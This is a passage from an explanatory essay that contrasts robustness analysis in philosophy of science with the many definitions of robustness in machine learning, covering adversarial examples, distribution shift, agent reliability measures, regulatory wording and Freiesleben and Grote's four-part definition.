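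The gain depends on how plausible the rival was and how well it fitted the earlier results. If the vital force had started with a probability of only 0.01, ruling it out would have raised a probability of 0.2 to just 0.202. Repeating an experiment with small changes can also become pointless. Once several kinds of pollen have moved, testing a hundredth kind adds almost nothing, because anyone who believes in a vital force would expect that kind to move too.

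### Whether the account extends to models

Schupbach applies the same reasoning to models. For example, the Volterra principle still holds in a model where prey can hide, which rules out the possibility that it holds only when they cannot.

In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris accepts the account for Brownian motion but rejects it for an important class of models that make incompatible assumptions about a system and are supposed to show that their shared result is true of it. Movements in the water would explain why Brown's particles moved. But if several models of an epidemic predict that a public health measure will end it, the measure's future success cannot explain why they predict this. To explain the predictions, a hypothesis would also have to say that the models are all adequate for telling whether the measure will work, and not by mere luck.

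Harris tests this requirement on an example from the philosopher Eric Winsberg. Two climate models imply that climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is above 2 °C. The models can't simulate clouds directly because their grid cells are roughly 50 to 100 kilometres across, much larger than a cloud. They use simplified rules for clouds instead, and the two models' rules are incompatible. If a scientist believes that at most one of the rules can be adequate, the hypothesis that both models are adequate has a probability of zero. If the scientist believes that the difference between the rules doesn't matter, the second model is bound to agree with the first, so no rival explanation predicts that it won't. According to Harris, being undecided between these views doesn't avoid the problem, since each view lacks something that Schupbach's account requires.

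This last step is doubtful, because an undecided person can give some credence to both possibilities. After seeing the first model's result, a scientist might give a probability of 0.3 to the hypothesis that the sensitivity is above 2 °C and both models are adequate, 0.3 to the rival explanation that the result depends on the first model's cloud rule and would disappear under the second, and 0.4 to everything else. If the second model then agrees, that rules out the rival explanation. Even if agreement was also certain under "everything else", the probability of the hypothesis rises from 0.3 to 0.43. The agreement therefore supports the hypothesis, although the remaining 0.57 includes the possibility that both models share some other flaw.

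Harris also describes a case in which agreement is good evidence even though the sources cannot all be reliable. A detective knows that exactly one of the people in a room witnessed a murder. The more of them separately name the same suspect, the more likely the witness is to be among those who have spoken. Suppose there are five people and four equally likely suspects, the witness tells the truth, and the others guess at random. If one person names a suspect, the probability that this suspect is guilty is 40%. It rises to 55% if two people name the same suspect, 70% if three do, 85% if four do, and 100% if all five do.

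Each person the detective hears from adds a fifth to the chance of having heard from the witness, and that chance is what matters. The detective doesn't need a single explanation for why they all agree, since most of them were guessing. Agreement among models could work the same way if the set were likely to include an adequate one. But the detective knows how many people are in the room and that one of them saw the murder, while climate scientists have no such assurance about their models.

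Lehtinen has a different worry about Schupbach's account: a modeller who is almost certain that the next model will agree must already consider the changed assumption irrelevant, and so has little to learn. But a result can favour a hypothesis without being almost certain under it. If the new result has a probability of 0.7 under the hypothesis and 0.2 under the rival, the likelihood ratio is 3.5 in favour of the hypothesis, and the modeller can still be surprised.

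### Naming what each method could have exposed

These arguments suggest a practical test. For each method that someone adds, name a rival explanation of the earlier agreement that the new method could have exposed. Then ask how plausible that rival was, and how likely the new method would have been to agree anyway if the rival were true. If nobody can name a rival, it is safest to treat the new result as a copy of an old one. For the bathroom scales, the answers might look like this:

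| Added weighing | Rival it could have exposed | Rival it leaves standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same scale again | A chance misreading | A worn spring |
| Another scale of the same model | A worn spring in the first scale | A calibration error at the factory |
| A scale from another manufacturer | A calibration error at the factory | The heavy coat |
| Any of the scales, without the coat | The heavy coat | An error common to all the manufacturers |

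The table also shows why counting the methods that agree can mislead. With the coat on, ten scales from ten manufacturers would all include its weight in their readings. One more weighing on the original scale, without the coat, would reveal the error.

The same test works for models, and sometimes the rival explanation turns out to be right. In the standard model that Kuorikoski and colleagues discuss, manufactured goods are costly to transport but farm goods are free to transport. Industry might gather in one region only because of this simplification. When economists added a cost for transporting farm goods, industry still gathered in one region if the cost was low, but stayed spread out if it was high. Trying more formulas for the cost of transporting manufactured goods would not have revealed this.

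## What machine learning researchers mean by robustness

Whereas robustness analysis compares several models, machine learning researchers usually take a single trained model, change the conditions in which it works, and measure how much worse it performs. They change different conditions and measure performance in different ways, so one paper may correctly call a model robust while another correctly calls it fragile.

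### Six definitions side by side

In the table, f is a trained model and x is an input. P is the distribution the training data came from, and Q is a different distribution that inputs may come from when the model is used. Error means the expected error rate on a distribution, and accuracy is 1 minus the error.

| Kind of robustness | Formula | What varies | What must stay fixed | Usual measurement |
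| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial | f(x + r) = f(x) for every change r smaller than ε | The input, in the most harmful way | The output | Attacks on test inputs, or a proof |
| Random corruption | Average accuracy over corruption types and strengths | The input, through noise, blur or fog | Accuracy | Artificially damaged test images |
| Natural shift | Accuracy on P − accuracy on Q | Where the inputs come from | Accuracy | A second set of unaltered images |
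| Worst case | Largest error on any Q in a set U | The distribution, within U | Error in the least favourable case | Error on the worst-off group |
| Performative | Error on P_f − error on P, where P_f is what P becomes once people react to f | The inputs, because of the model's own predictions | Error | Follow-up after deployment, or simulation |
| Outliers in training | Error after training on contaminated data − error after training on clean data | A share of the training examples | The quality of the finished model | Training again on contaminated data |

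An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a model get it wrong. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, mentions a small sticker that makes a model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, state the adversarial formula for safety-critical systems such as those in aircraft. They call the property local robustness because it concerns the inputs close to one particular input.

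The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so a model that mistakes a certain 7 for a 1, and makes the same mistake on every similar image, is robust at that image. In experiments, researchers therefore usually run an attack, a program that searches for harmful changes, and count the test images that the model still gets right. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust at that image, but if the attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A mathematical proof would settle whether the model is robust, but Vaquet, Kuhl and colleagues, in *Beyond Performance*, describe such proofs as currently infeasible for large modern networks.

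Even the size of a change depends on how one measures it. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Taori, Dave and colleagues ran attacks with L∞ limits of up to 2/255 and L2 limits of up to 0.5, on a scale where each number runs from 0 to 1, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Shifting all of them by 2/255 stays within the L∞ limit, but the L2 size of that change is about 3, six times the L2 limit. A shift of 0.5 in one number is within the L2 limit but about 64 times the L∞ limit.

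Researchers don't search for the worst change when they test a model on random corruption. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) follows the common procedure of averaging accuracy over 15 types of corruption at five strengths each. This average can hide total failure in some conditions. A model that scores 70% in 70 of the 75 conditions and 0% in the other five averages 65.3%, higher than a model that scores 65% in all of them.

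To test models on natural shifts, researchers collect new images instead of damaging old ones. Taori and colleagues chose test sets whose labels people had carefully checked, so that an ideal model would do about equally well on the old and new images. Any large drop in performance on the new images therefore suggests a weakness in the model rather than bad labels.

Worst-case robustness is how well a model performs on the worst distribution in a set, such as the set of all mixtures of certain groups. Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs, mostly shows water birds in front of water and land birds in front of land. Suppose that 95% of the photographs have the usual background, and that a model gets 98% of these right but only 24% of the others. Its average accuracy is about 94%. It would be 61% if usual and unusual backgrounds were equally common, and 24% in the worst mixture, which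 has only unusual backgrounds.

Performative shifts arise because people respond to a model. Hornischer's example is a bank whose loan decisions lead applicants to change the details the model uses. For instance, a model might favour applicants with savings and be wrong about 10% of past cases. If another 5% of applicants, all of whom will default, now borrow money for a day to look like savers, its error rate rises to 15%. No test on the old data could have revealed this, because applicants had no reason to do so until the bank used the model.

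In the older, statistical sense, robustness means resistance to outliers. If five thermometer readings are 49, 50, 50, 51 and, through a typing error, 500, their mean is 140 but their median is still 50. Mislabelled images can distort a trained model as the typing error distorts the mean. This sense concerns variation in the training data, so a method that copes well with bad labels may still produce a model that a sticker can fool.

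Vaquet and colleagues add further uses of the word. For language models, it means withstanding rephrased prompts, instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection), and attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules (jailbreaking). For models that learn from a continuous stream of data, it means adapting well when the data change, so a robust model has to change too. In particle physics, *FlexCAST* (Nachman and Noll, 2025) calls a data analysis procedure robust if as many settings as possible give meaningful results, even if those results differ.

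### Two models and a useless third

Suppose model A scores 95% on familiar data and 80% on shifted data, while model B scores 85% and 78%. Model A is more robust if robustness is measured by accuracy on shifted data, but model B is more robust if it is measured by how much accuracy drops.

| Measure | A | B | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on shifted data | 80% | 78% | A |
| Drop in percentage points | 15 | 7 | B |
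| Share of accuracy kept | 84% | 92% | B |
| Accuracy beyond the expected level | −2 | +5 | B |

The last row uses what Taori and colleagues call effective robustness. They found that a model's accuracy on familiar images predicts its accuracy on shifted ones quite well, and they fitted a curve β to this trend using models without any special training for robustness. Effective robustness is how far a model lies above or below the curve:

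effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on familiar data)

The figures in the table assume that the curve predicts 82% for A and 73% for B. Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy when researchers apply a new training method to a model. If applying such a method to A produced B, the method's relative robustness would be 78 − 80 = −2. Taori and colleagues regard a method as useful only if both quantities are positive.

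This happens with real models. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data to try to make a model harder to fool. Taori and colleagues tested adversarially trained models on the worst of several nearly identical video frames. On one set of videos, the models scored an average of 6.7 points above the curve. But among models of one common design, the training lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points.

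A beats B on both familiar and shifted data, so a person who only wants correct answers should choose A for any mixture of the two. B's smaller drop is still useful because it makes B's score on familiar data a better forecast of its score on shifted data, and a researcher may want to find out why the drop is so small. B might also do better than A under a more severe shift, but two scores per model are not enough to tell.

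A program that answers "seven" to every image of a digit is useless, but it satisfies the adversarial formula for any ε because no change to the image affects its output. If all ten digits are equally common, it scores 10% on both clean and blurred images, so its drop is zero and it keeps all of its accuracy. It ranks above A and B on both of these measures.

Hornischer proves that requiring a model to satisfy the adversarial formula everywhere tends to make it useless in this way. Suppose a model classifies an image as a 2, and someone gradually turns the image into a 3 through steps smaller than ε. If the model is robust at the first image, it must classify the second as a 2. If it is also robust at the second, it must classify the third as a 2, and so on until it classifies a clear 3 as a 2. So if every realistic image can be turned into every other through such steps, with each image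 along the way also realistic, a model that is robust wherever it answers "2" must give that answer for all realistic images or for none.

One response is to let ε differ from image to image and require only that each image have some safe distance. Hornischer considers this too weak. Neural networks usually compute continuous functions, so if a network reports a stop sign whenever its estimated probability exceeds 0.9, an image at 0.91 automatically has some safe distance, perhaps a tiny one. A third version requires only that most nearby images get the same answer:

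probability that f(x′) = f(x), for a random x′ near x, > τ

Here τ is a threshold such as 0.7. This allows some failures near the border between a 2 and a 3, and Hornischer regards it as a promising start. Reporting the share of test images that survive an attack also avoids the problem, because it doesn't require every image to survive.

### Whether one kind of robustness brings another

If all these definitions described one quality, a model that did well on one should tend to do well on the others. Taori and colleagues tested this in 2020 with 204 image classifiers in 213 test conditions. Their main natural shift was ImageNetV2, a new test set that some of them had built by repeating the procedure used to create ImageNet. Across the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to random corruption and −0.05 with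 robustness to adversarial attacks. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation between models.

Averaging over many corruptions may have hidden some useful ones. Robustness to blur and brightness changes correlated more closely with robustness to new datasets than the average did. But models trained on blurred or brightened images improved little on the new datasets. Training on much more data sometimes helped. In the best case, it cut the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, though another model trained on 300 times the usual amount of data was slightly below the curve.

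Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with 326 newer and older models. They measured robustness as the share of accuracy that a model keeps under attack, under corruption, and on images from other domains, such as sketches and silhouettes. Adversarial robustness had no statistically significant correlation with either of the other two. In a sample of 326, a correlation of roughly 0.11 would already be significant, so any overall link must be very weak. They also compared groups of similar models with different training:

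| Models | Accuracy | Kept under attack | Kept under corruption | Kept in other domains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard (11 models) | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Standard (19 models) | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Long training recipe, "A1" | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Standard (24 models) | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Vision-language | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

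Adversarial training greatly increased robustness to attacks but made little difference to the other two kinds. Hesse and colleagues conclude that it improves robustness in other domains, although the change from 0.60 to 0.63 is not significant even by their loosest test. Multiplying robustness by accuracy gives a rough estimate of how many images from other domains the models got right, which is about 49% for the standard models and 47% for the adversarially trained ones. As with model B, the share of accuracy kept went up while the number of correct answers probably went down.

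The A1 recipe combines several newer training techniques and runs through the training data 600 times. It made models nearly four times as robust to attacks, but they kept only 6% of their accuracy on corrupted images. Hesse and colleagues suggest that long training moves the borders between categories further from the training images but also fits the model too closely to them. They did not test this explanation, and a drop this large deserves a separate check.

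Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, did as well on average in the other domains as on ordinary photographs. This may be partly because their huge training collections already include sketches and similar pictures. Whether a test set counts as a shift for a model depends on that model's training data. Hesse and colleagues found that vision-language models also outperformed others trained on similarly large collections, so the amount of data is probably not the whole explanation.

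### How adversarial training can help or harm

Earlier research had found that adversarial training can make models rely more on misleading clues, such as the background of a bird photograph. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, show that it can also do the opposite. They analyse a simple classifier that adds up evidence from two features, which in this example are the bird and the background. Its accuracy on a group of photographs is

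½ × [1 + erf((m₁ ± w·m₂) / √(2(m₁ + w²·m₂)))]

where erf is a standard function that rises from −1 to 1. The numbers m₁ and m₂ describe how clearly the bird and the background each separate into two types, and w is the weight that the classifier gives to the background. The plus sign applies to photographs with the usual background and the minus sign to the others.

If m₁ is 1, m₂ is 4 and w is 0.5, the formula gives the 98% and 24% accuracies from the earlier Waterbirds example. Lowering w to 0.1 changes them to 92% and 72%. Accuracy on the familiar mixture falls from 94% to 91%, but accuracy when both backgrounds are equally common rises from 61% to 82%. A training algorithm that uses only familiar photographs will therefore select the larger weight.

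A rough calculation shows how adversarial changes can shift this weight. Suppose the bird and the background each give a signal of strength 1, and the background points to the right answer in 75% of the training photographs. The background's signal towards the right answer is then 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average, half as much as the bird's. An L∞ attack moves both features by the same amount towards the wrong answer, say 0.25. This leaves 0.75 for the bird and 0.25, a third as much, for the background, so training on the altered photographs favours a classifier that relies more on the bird.

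The effect reverses if the background is a stronger clue. If its signal is twice as strong and points to the right answer in 95% of photographs, the background is worth 1.8 on average and the bird is worth 1. The same attack lowers these values to 1.55 and 0.75, so the background matters even more relative to the bird than before. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that L∞ changes reduced reliance on the misleading feature when the training data were moderately biased, but did so in heavily biased data only when the real feature was easy to learn. Their evidence comes from mathematics and artificial data, so it shows that both outcomes are possible but not which is more common with real photographs.

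*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), which compares image models trained in several ways, also finds that rankings depend on the test. On corrupted images, a fine-tuned model scored 75.5%, a model trained from scratch 72.2%, and three models trained to imitate another model between 70.7% and 71.2%. The models ranked in a different order on natural shifts, although the comparison includes only one fine-tuned model and one trained from scratch.

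*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* combines two tests by attacking images from a shifted distribution. Its method, which adjusts only some of a model's parameters, had the highest accuracy under attack for every shift. But on shifted images that were not attacked, it lost a smaller share of its accuracy than full adversarial training did on only three of five benchmarks.

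### Language models that stay the same for the wrong reason

Researchers now apply similar measures to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They made tools fail at random, changed the format of data, and rephrased the instructions. For each kind of change, they calculated

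robustness = accuracy after the change / accuracy before it, or 1 if this is smaller

Most of the models scored close to 1 for tool failures and changed formats, but their scores for rephrased instructions varied widely. A model that handled a broken tool could still fail when a customer wrote "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Rabanser and colleagues average the three scores, which can hide this weakness, since an agent that scores 1, 1 and 0.7 gets 0.9.

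They designed their measures to be independent of ability, so an agent that solves 5% of its tasks both before and after a change gets a perfect score of 1. They also treat stability over repeated runs as a separate property, consistency, though other researchers might well have called this robustness too. If p is the share of runs in which an agent solves a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always fails or always succeeds gets a 1, while one that succeeds in three of five runs gets only 0.04.

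For language models, it is also harder to say what should stay fixed. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) asked whether three small open models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, give weaker support to established science when a user expresses doubt. Cheon collected 135,000 answers about climate change, vaccines and evolution, counted phrases that assert the scientific consensus, and compared the answers given to neutral users and strongly sceptical users.

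On climate change, Llama's rate of such phrases nearly tripled, from 0.066 to 0.185. Qwen's rose by 0.054, and Mistral's by only 0.002. Mistral was therefore the most robust of the three and Llama the least, if robustness means giving the same output. But all three were robust if it means continuing to support the consensus, and Llama's support became firmer. The result also depends on the scale, since none of the models changed much when an automated judge graded the answers from 0 to 3.

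Cheon then used a probe to look for the reason behind Mistral's stability. The probe was a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or sceptical. It was right every time for Llama and Qwen, but at best 72% of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral's answers stayed the same because the model hardly detected the scepticism, and calls such robustness accidental. This may go a little too far, since 72% is clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. An experiment that replaced part of Llama's internal activity to test whether it caused the change in the answers was also inconclusive.

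Mistral's stability did not last through longer conversations, and its answers became more assertive after five rounds of growing pressure. Llama's average barely changed over the same five rounds, but its statements of fact became weaker while its corrections of myths became stronger. Scepticism also strengthened Llama's rebuttals of climate myths but slightly weakened its rebuttals of vaccine myths. A test with one message about one subject would not have shown these differences.

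### Words that official definitions leave open

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring or medicine, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers must state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. The Act treats adversarial examples and deliberately corrupted training data as cybersecurity problems, although many machine learning researchers would consider them robustness problems.

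NIST uses "robustness" and "generalizability" to mean the same property, which it defines as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances". A draft standard from ISO/IEC, a partnership of two international standards bodies, is narrower and refers to "locally varying conditions". The draft covers statistical tests of neural networks, which can complement mathematical proofs. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), an earlier technical report on neural networks, surveys ways to assess robustness but sets no requirements.

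| Source | Wording | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delseny and colleagues | "small" perturbations | How to measure size, and where the limit lies |
| Hornischer | "relevantly similar" inputs | Which inputs count as similar |
| NIST | "a variety of circumstances" | Which circumstances, and how much loss is acceptable |
| ISO/IEC draft | "locally varying conditions" | How far "locally" extends |
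| European Commission | "appropriate level" | The threshold |
| European Commission | "as resilient as possible" | How much cost or lost accuracy is worth accepting |

These gaps are a matter of vagueness, because the definitions state no range or threshold. Some vagueness is sensible in a law that covers many kinds of system, since a tolerable error rate for sorting job applications might be intolerable for detecting tumours. Delseny and colleagues point out that the analyst has to choose how to measure similarity, because no measure is objectively correct. But leaving the range unstated is a problem, because which model performs best can depend on it. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests image classifiers on gradually stronger shifts, such as snow or a cartoon style, and the ranking of the models changes as some of these shifts get stronger. Two laboratories using the same measure could therefore recommend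 different models because they tested at different strengths, and stating the strength would resolve their disagreement.

Divergence is a separate problem that remains after everyone has stated their ranges and thresholds. Under the international definitions, a system is robust if it maintains "its level of performance". Taken literally, this compares a system with itself, so it ranks B above A, and the program that always answers "seven" above both. The AI Act requires an appropriate level of robustness, which could instead mean a minimum accuracy on shifted data.

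Suppose one regulator requires that accuracy fall by no more than 10 percentage points on a certain test set, and another requires at least 79% accuracy on the same set. Both rules are precise, but B passes only the first and A passes only the second. A regulator who adopted both rules would have to reject both models.

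## Why the meanings diverge and whether one definition can unite them

Philosophers of science have argued about robustness since the 1960s, but their work does not seem to offer a definition that would settle the regulators' conflict. In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) decided that machine learning could not adopt a definition from Levins, Wimsatt, Orzack and Sober, Woodward, Weisberg or Schupbach, so they wrote a new one.

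### What machine learning took from philosophy

Some works do connect the two literatures. Freiesleben and Grote build on the philosophers' debate. Hornischer cites Weisberg, Woodward and Schupbach, but only in a list of open questions, which presents robustness analysis as something machine learning might still adopt. Both papers appeared in *Synthese*, a philosophy journal, so it is philosophers rather than engineers who are bringing the idea to machine learning.

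Robustness analysis also reached machine learning by a more practical route, through computer simulation. Durán and Formanek, in *Grounds for trust* (2019), took robustness analysis from Weisberg as one reason to trust simulations that nobody can follow step by step. Researchers build a varied set of models and look for a result that the models share. According to Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, later work applied Durán and Formanek's approach, called computational reliabilism, to machine learning in healthcare. But they summarize robustness analysis as testing "the model under heterogeneous settings". The settings now vary instead of the models, so the meaning has shifted from the agreement sense to the stability sense.

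Other works share only the word "robustness". *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) defines it as a trained model's ability to keep predicting reliably under specified changes in its input, and does not mention agreement. A paper can also cite Levins without adopting his concept of robustness. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), which is about generative AI, cites his 1966 paper for the trade-off between generality, realism and precision.

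The stability sense was also used outside philosophy. *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (2008) lists engineering, logistics, ecology, computer science and statistics among the fields that already studied robustness. In statistics, an estimator is robust if it performs well enough when its assumptions fail, and *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) describes robust statistics as assessing the stability of inferences. Statistics and engineering are therefore more likely sources for machine learning's usage than Levins, although a similar meaning does not prove descent. The word was not central to machine learning teaching. Freiesleben and Grote did not find it in the index of any of three influential textbooks published between 2009 and 2016.

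Machine learning researchers also argue from agreement, usually under names other than robustness. For example, *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) discusses a standard statistical model in which agreement among sources is evidence if the sources are independent given the truth.

### Three differences in method

In Weisberg's procedure, modellers collect varied models, find the structure that produces their shared result and interpret that structure as a cause. Freiesleben and Grote see three differences between this procedure and practice in machine learning.

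One reason the meanings diverge is that machine learning researchers value prediction over representation. An ecologist who derives the Volterra principle wants the equations to capture how predators and prey affect each other. Someone who trains a pneumonia classifier cares whether its decision rule matches the disease only to the extent that this improves the predictions, so there may be no core assumption to interpret. But anyone who wants good predictions when conditions change also has a reason to care what the model represents. Freiesleben and Grote mention a pneumonia model that relied on irrelevant details such as hooks at the edges of the X-rays. Relying on hooks doesn't lower the test score if the test images have the same hooks, but it leads to wrong diagnoses in hospitals that don't use them.

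Trained models are also opaque. An ecologist can see the same predation term in two sets of equations, but nobody can find a common mechanism by reading millions of parameters. Networks with quite different parameters can also perform similarly, so two networks that agree may have no obvious part in common. Levins wanted models that people could understand, and machine learning researchers mostly gave this up for accuracy.

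Finally, machine learning researchers test one model on many datasets, whereas philosophers discuss many models of the same phenomenon. When machine learning researchers do train several different models, they typically merge them into a single model, called an ensemble, to get better predictions, and don't examine what the models have in common.

This last difference separates the two senses most, because in both cases the conclusion is about whatever stays fixed. When ecologists vary their models of one lake, agreement among the models can be evidence about the lake, whereas an auditor who varies the X-rays given to one classifier and finds that its accuracy is stable has evidence about the classifier. Opacity and the preference for prediction help explain why machine learning settled on the second kind of test, but a researcher who uses opaque models and prefers prediction could still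 compare several models.

Computer simulations fall in between. Climate scientists check their models against past climates, much as an auditor checks a classifier on known cases, but they also compare the models with one another. Freiesleben and Grote find useful parallels between simulations and machine learning. For instance, the philosopher Florian Boge has pointed out that physicists have to retune the parameters of complex simulations for each context, and the same is true of trained models. But Freiesleben and Grote judge the existing accounts too closely tied to climate science and particle physics to serve as a general theory, and some problems, such as adversarial attacks, are specific to machine learning.

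### Why the field has so many definitions

Machine learning researchers also disagree with each other about what robustness means, and their field's differences from philosophy do not explain why. Freiesleben and Grote consider three conceptual explanations. People may want robustness for different purposes, the word may cover phenomena with no shared structure, or it may be a loose name for something that other concepts already describe better. Freiesleben and Grote accept the first and reject the other two.

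The meanings of robustness diverge partly because people with different purposes have good reason to test different things. Someone who builds self-driving cars has to worry about attackers who put misleading patches on road signs. An epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus has little to fear from attackers, but people may respond to the forecast by changing their behavior and so make it wrong.

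Differences in purpose don't explain every difference in meaning. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reports that within computer vision alone, researchers have used "robustness" for resistance to attacks, performance on corrupted images, generalization to new domains, and even ordinary performance on held-out test data. The word "accuracy" would serve the purpose of this last use just as well.

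Publication incentives may explain some of the remaining divergence. Freiesleben and Grote suggest that a researcher who wants to publish at a major conference does better with a narrow, well-defined problem than with a general theory, so each group defines robustness as something it can measure. They do not develop this idea or offer evidence for it. ACM Queue's *Research for Practice* recommends that authors avoid terms that conflict with other definitions, and says that departures from good practice are frequent in the field. Incentives could explain those departures, but so could carelessness. Comparing papers about a single application would be a better test. If definitions still varied with the benchmark each group had built, differences in purpose could not be the reason.

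Different kinds of robustness can share a structure even if having one does not bring another. A waterproof watch and a shockproof watch both keep time through a certain range of treatment, though a watch can be one without being the other. The weak correlations that Taori and colleagues and Hesse and colleagues found between kinds of robustness therefore do not support the claim that the kinds share no structure. Freiesleben and Grote reject that claim by giving a definition that covers the various kinds. This succeeds if "shared structure" means a common form, but it does not show that the kinds have a common cause or that one training method could improve them all.

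Grote returned to the problem with Huang in *Fixing Foundational Concepts in Machine Learning*, which uses robustness as its example of a concept that can fail to unify a field. They warn that two claims about a model may seem contradictory only because researchers defined the word differently, as with models A and B, each of which is more robust on some measures. They also accept that some variety helps new ideas take hold. Researchers will adopt a repaired concept, they argue, only if it is measurable and stays close to the old one, but a few influential papers or a revised textbook might then be enough to spread it. Computer scientists have also tried to repair the concept. For example, *A.I. Robustness*, by Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, surveys the field to reconcile its terminology and sorts the work into three taxonomies.

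### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

Freiesleben and Grote's definition has four parts. The target is what must stay stable, such as a classifier's accuracy. The modifier is what someone changes, such as the scanner that produces the images. The domain is the range of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. The target is robust to the modifier if no change within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols, with target T, modifier M, domain D, tolerance α and a measure of distance d:

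for every m in D: d(T, T under do(M = m)) ≤ α

In the mathematics of causation, do(M = m) means that someone sets the modifier M to m and lets everything else follow. This can differ from observing cases where the modifier happens to be m.

Their running example is a classifier that detects COVID-19 in X-rays, which a hospital might want to use with other scanners. The causal wording matters because different scanners may be used on different patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier is right about 96% of seriously ill patients and 84% of the rest with a fixed scanner, but only 90% and 70% with a portable one. The hospital uses the portable scanner mostly at the bedside, so 85% of its patients are seriously ill, compared with 25% for the fixed scanner. The classifier's accuracy in the hospital's records is then 87% for both scanners, and it looks perfectly robust. But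 the formula concerns what would happen if the hospital sent the fixed scanner's patients to the portable one, and accuracy would then drop to 75%.

The other parts of the definition also affect the verdict. Suppose the classifier's accuracy is 90% on images from the scanner used for training, and 88%, 86% and 79% when the same patients are scanned on scanners B, C and D. On the original scanner, it detects 90% of infected patients and clears 90% of healthy ones. On C, it detects only 75% of infected patients but clears 97% of healthy ones, which gives an accuracy of 86% if half of the patients are infected.

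| Target | Domain | Tolerance | Largest change | Robust? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | B and C | 5 points | 4 points | Yes |
| Accuracy | B, C and D | 5 points | 11 points | No |
| Accuracy | B, C and D | 12 points | 11 points | Yes |
| Share of infected patients detected | B and C | 5 points | at least 15 points | No |

The target could also be each patient's diagnosis. Two scanners might both give 90% accuracy but lead to errors on different patients, so switching scanners could change the diagnosis for up to 20% of patients.

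The modifier can come from almost any stage in building and using a model, as long as that stage comes before the target. An auditor can change the deployment data, while a developer might change the training data, the training algorithm or its settings. Freiesleben and Grote distinguish testing a finished model from improving it. If the hospital's classifier fails on X-rays from other scanners, a developer could train a new one on X-rays with altered backgrounds, but the new model would need its own test.

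### Robustness, generalization and uncertainty

Freiesleben and Grote still have to show that robustness is not another name for an established concept such as generalization. In machine learning, generalization usually means low error on new data from the same distribution as the training data. A classifier can perform well on new patients imaged with the scanner used for its training data and fail on images from every other scanner, so generalization in this sense is not enough for robustness.

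Freiesleben and Grote call generalization necessary for robustness, but their definition does not require it. A classifier that gives every patient the same diagnosis has perfectly stable diagnoses. They describe such cases as trivially robust, since the modifier has no effect on the target, and consider an analysis of robustness meaningful only for a model that already generalizes well enough. This condition excludes useless models, but it is not part of the definition.

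Extrapolation, which means predicting for inputs beyond the range of the training data, is also too narrow to define robustness. It assumes that the relationship between inputs and answers stays the same, but robustness also covers changes in that relationship. In 2020, a dry cough and loss of smell were strong signs of COVID-19, but they were less common with the variants of 2022. A model trained on the earlier patients could be given familiar symptoms that now indicate something else.

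Freiesleben and Grote argue less convincingly against a closer rival, out-of-distribution generalization, which refers to performance on data from a different distribution. They object that the term doesn't specify which distribution, or how large a loss is acceptable. But their own definition also leaves both to be specified, and someone could specify them for the older term in the same way. Their better argument is that robustness can also apply to targets other than performance, such as individual predictions.

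Uncertainty quantification, which estimates how far a result might be off, differs from robustness in how it treats unlikely events. Suppose a hospital takes 99% of its X-rays on a scanner where the classifier is 90% accurate and 1% on an old one where it is 40% accurate. The expected accuracy is 89.5%, so the old scanner hardly matters when each case is weighted by its probability. But if the domain includes both scanners and the tolerance is 5 points, the classifier is not robust, because one failure anywhere in the domain is enough to rule robustness out. Freiesleben and Grote therefore regard the two as complementary. Robustness offers a guarantee for the worst case in the domain, and uncertainty estimates help with individual predictions when no such guarantee exists.

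This strictness makes the definition an awkward fit for some common practices. For example, the usual average over 75 image corruption conditions fits only if the whole mixture is treated as a single change. The definition allows this, but the guarantee then applies only to the mixture, not to any individual condition in it.

### What the definition leaves to its user

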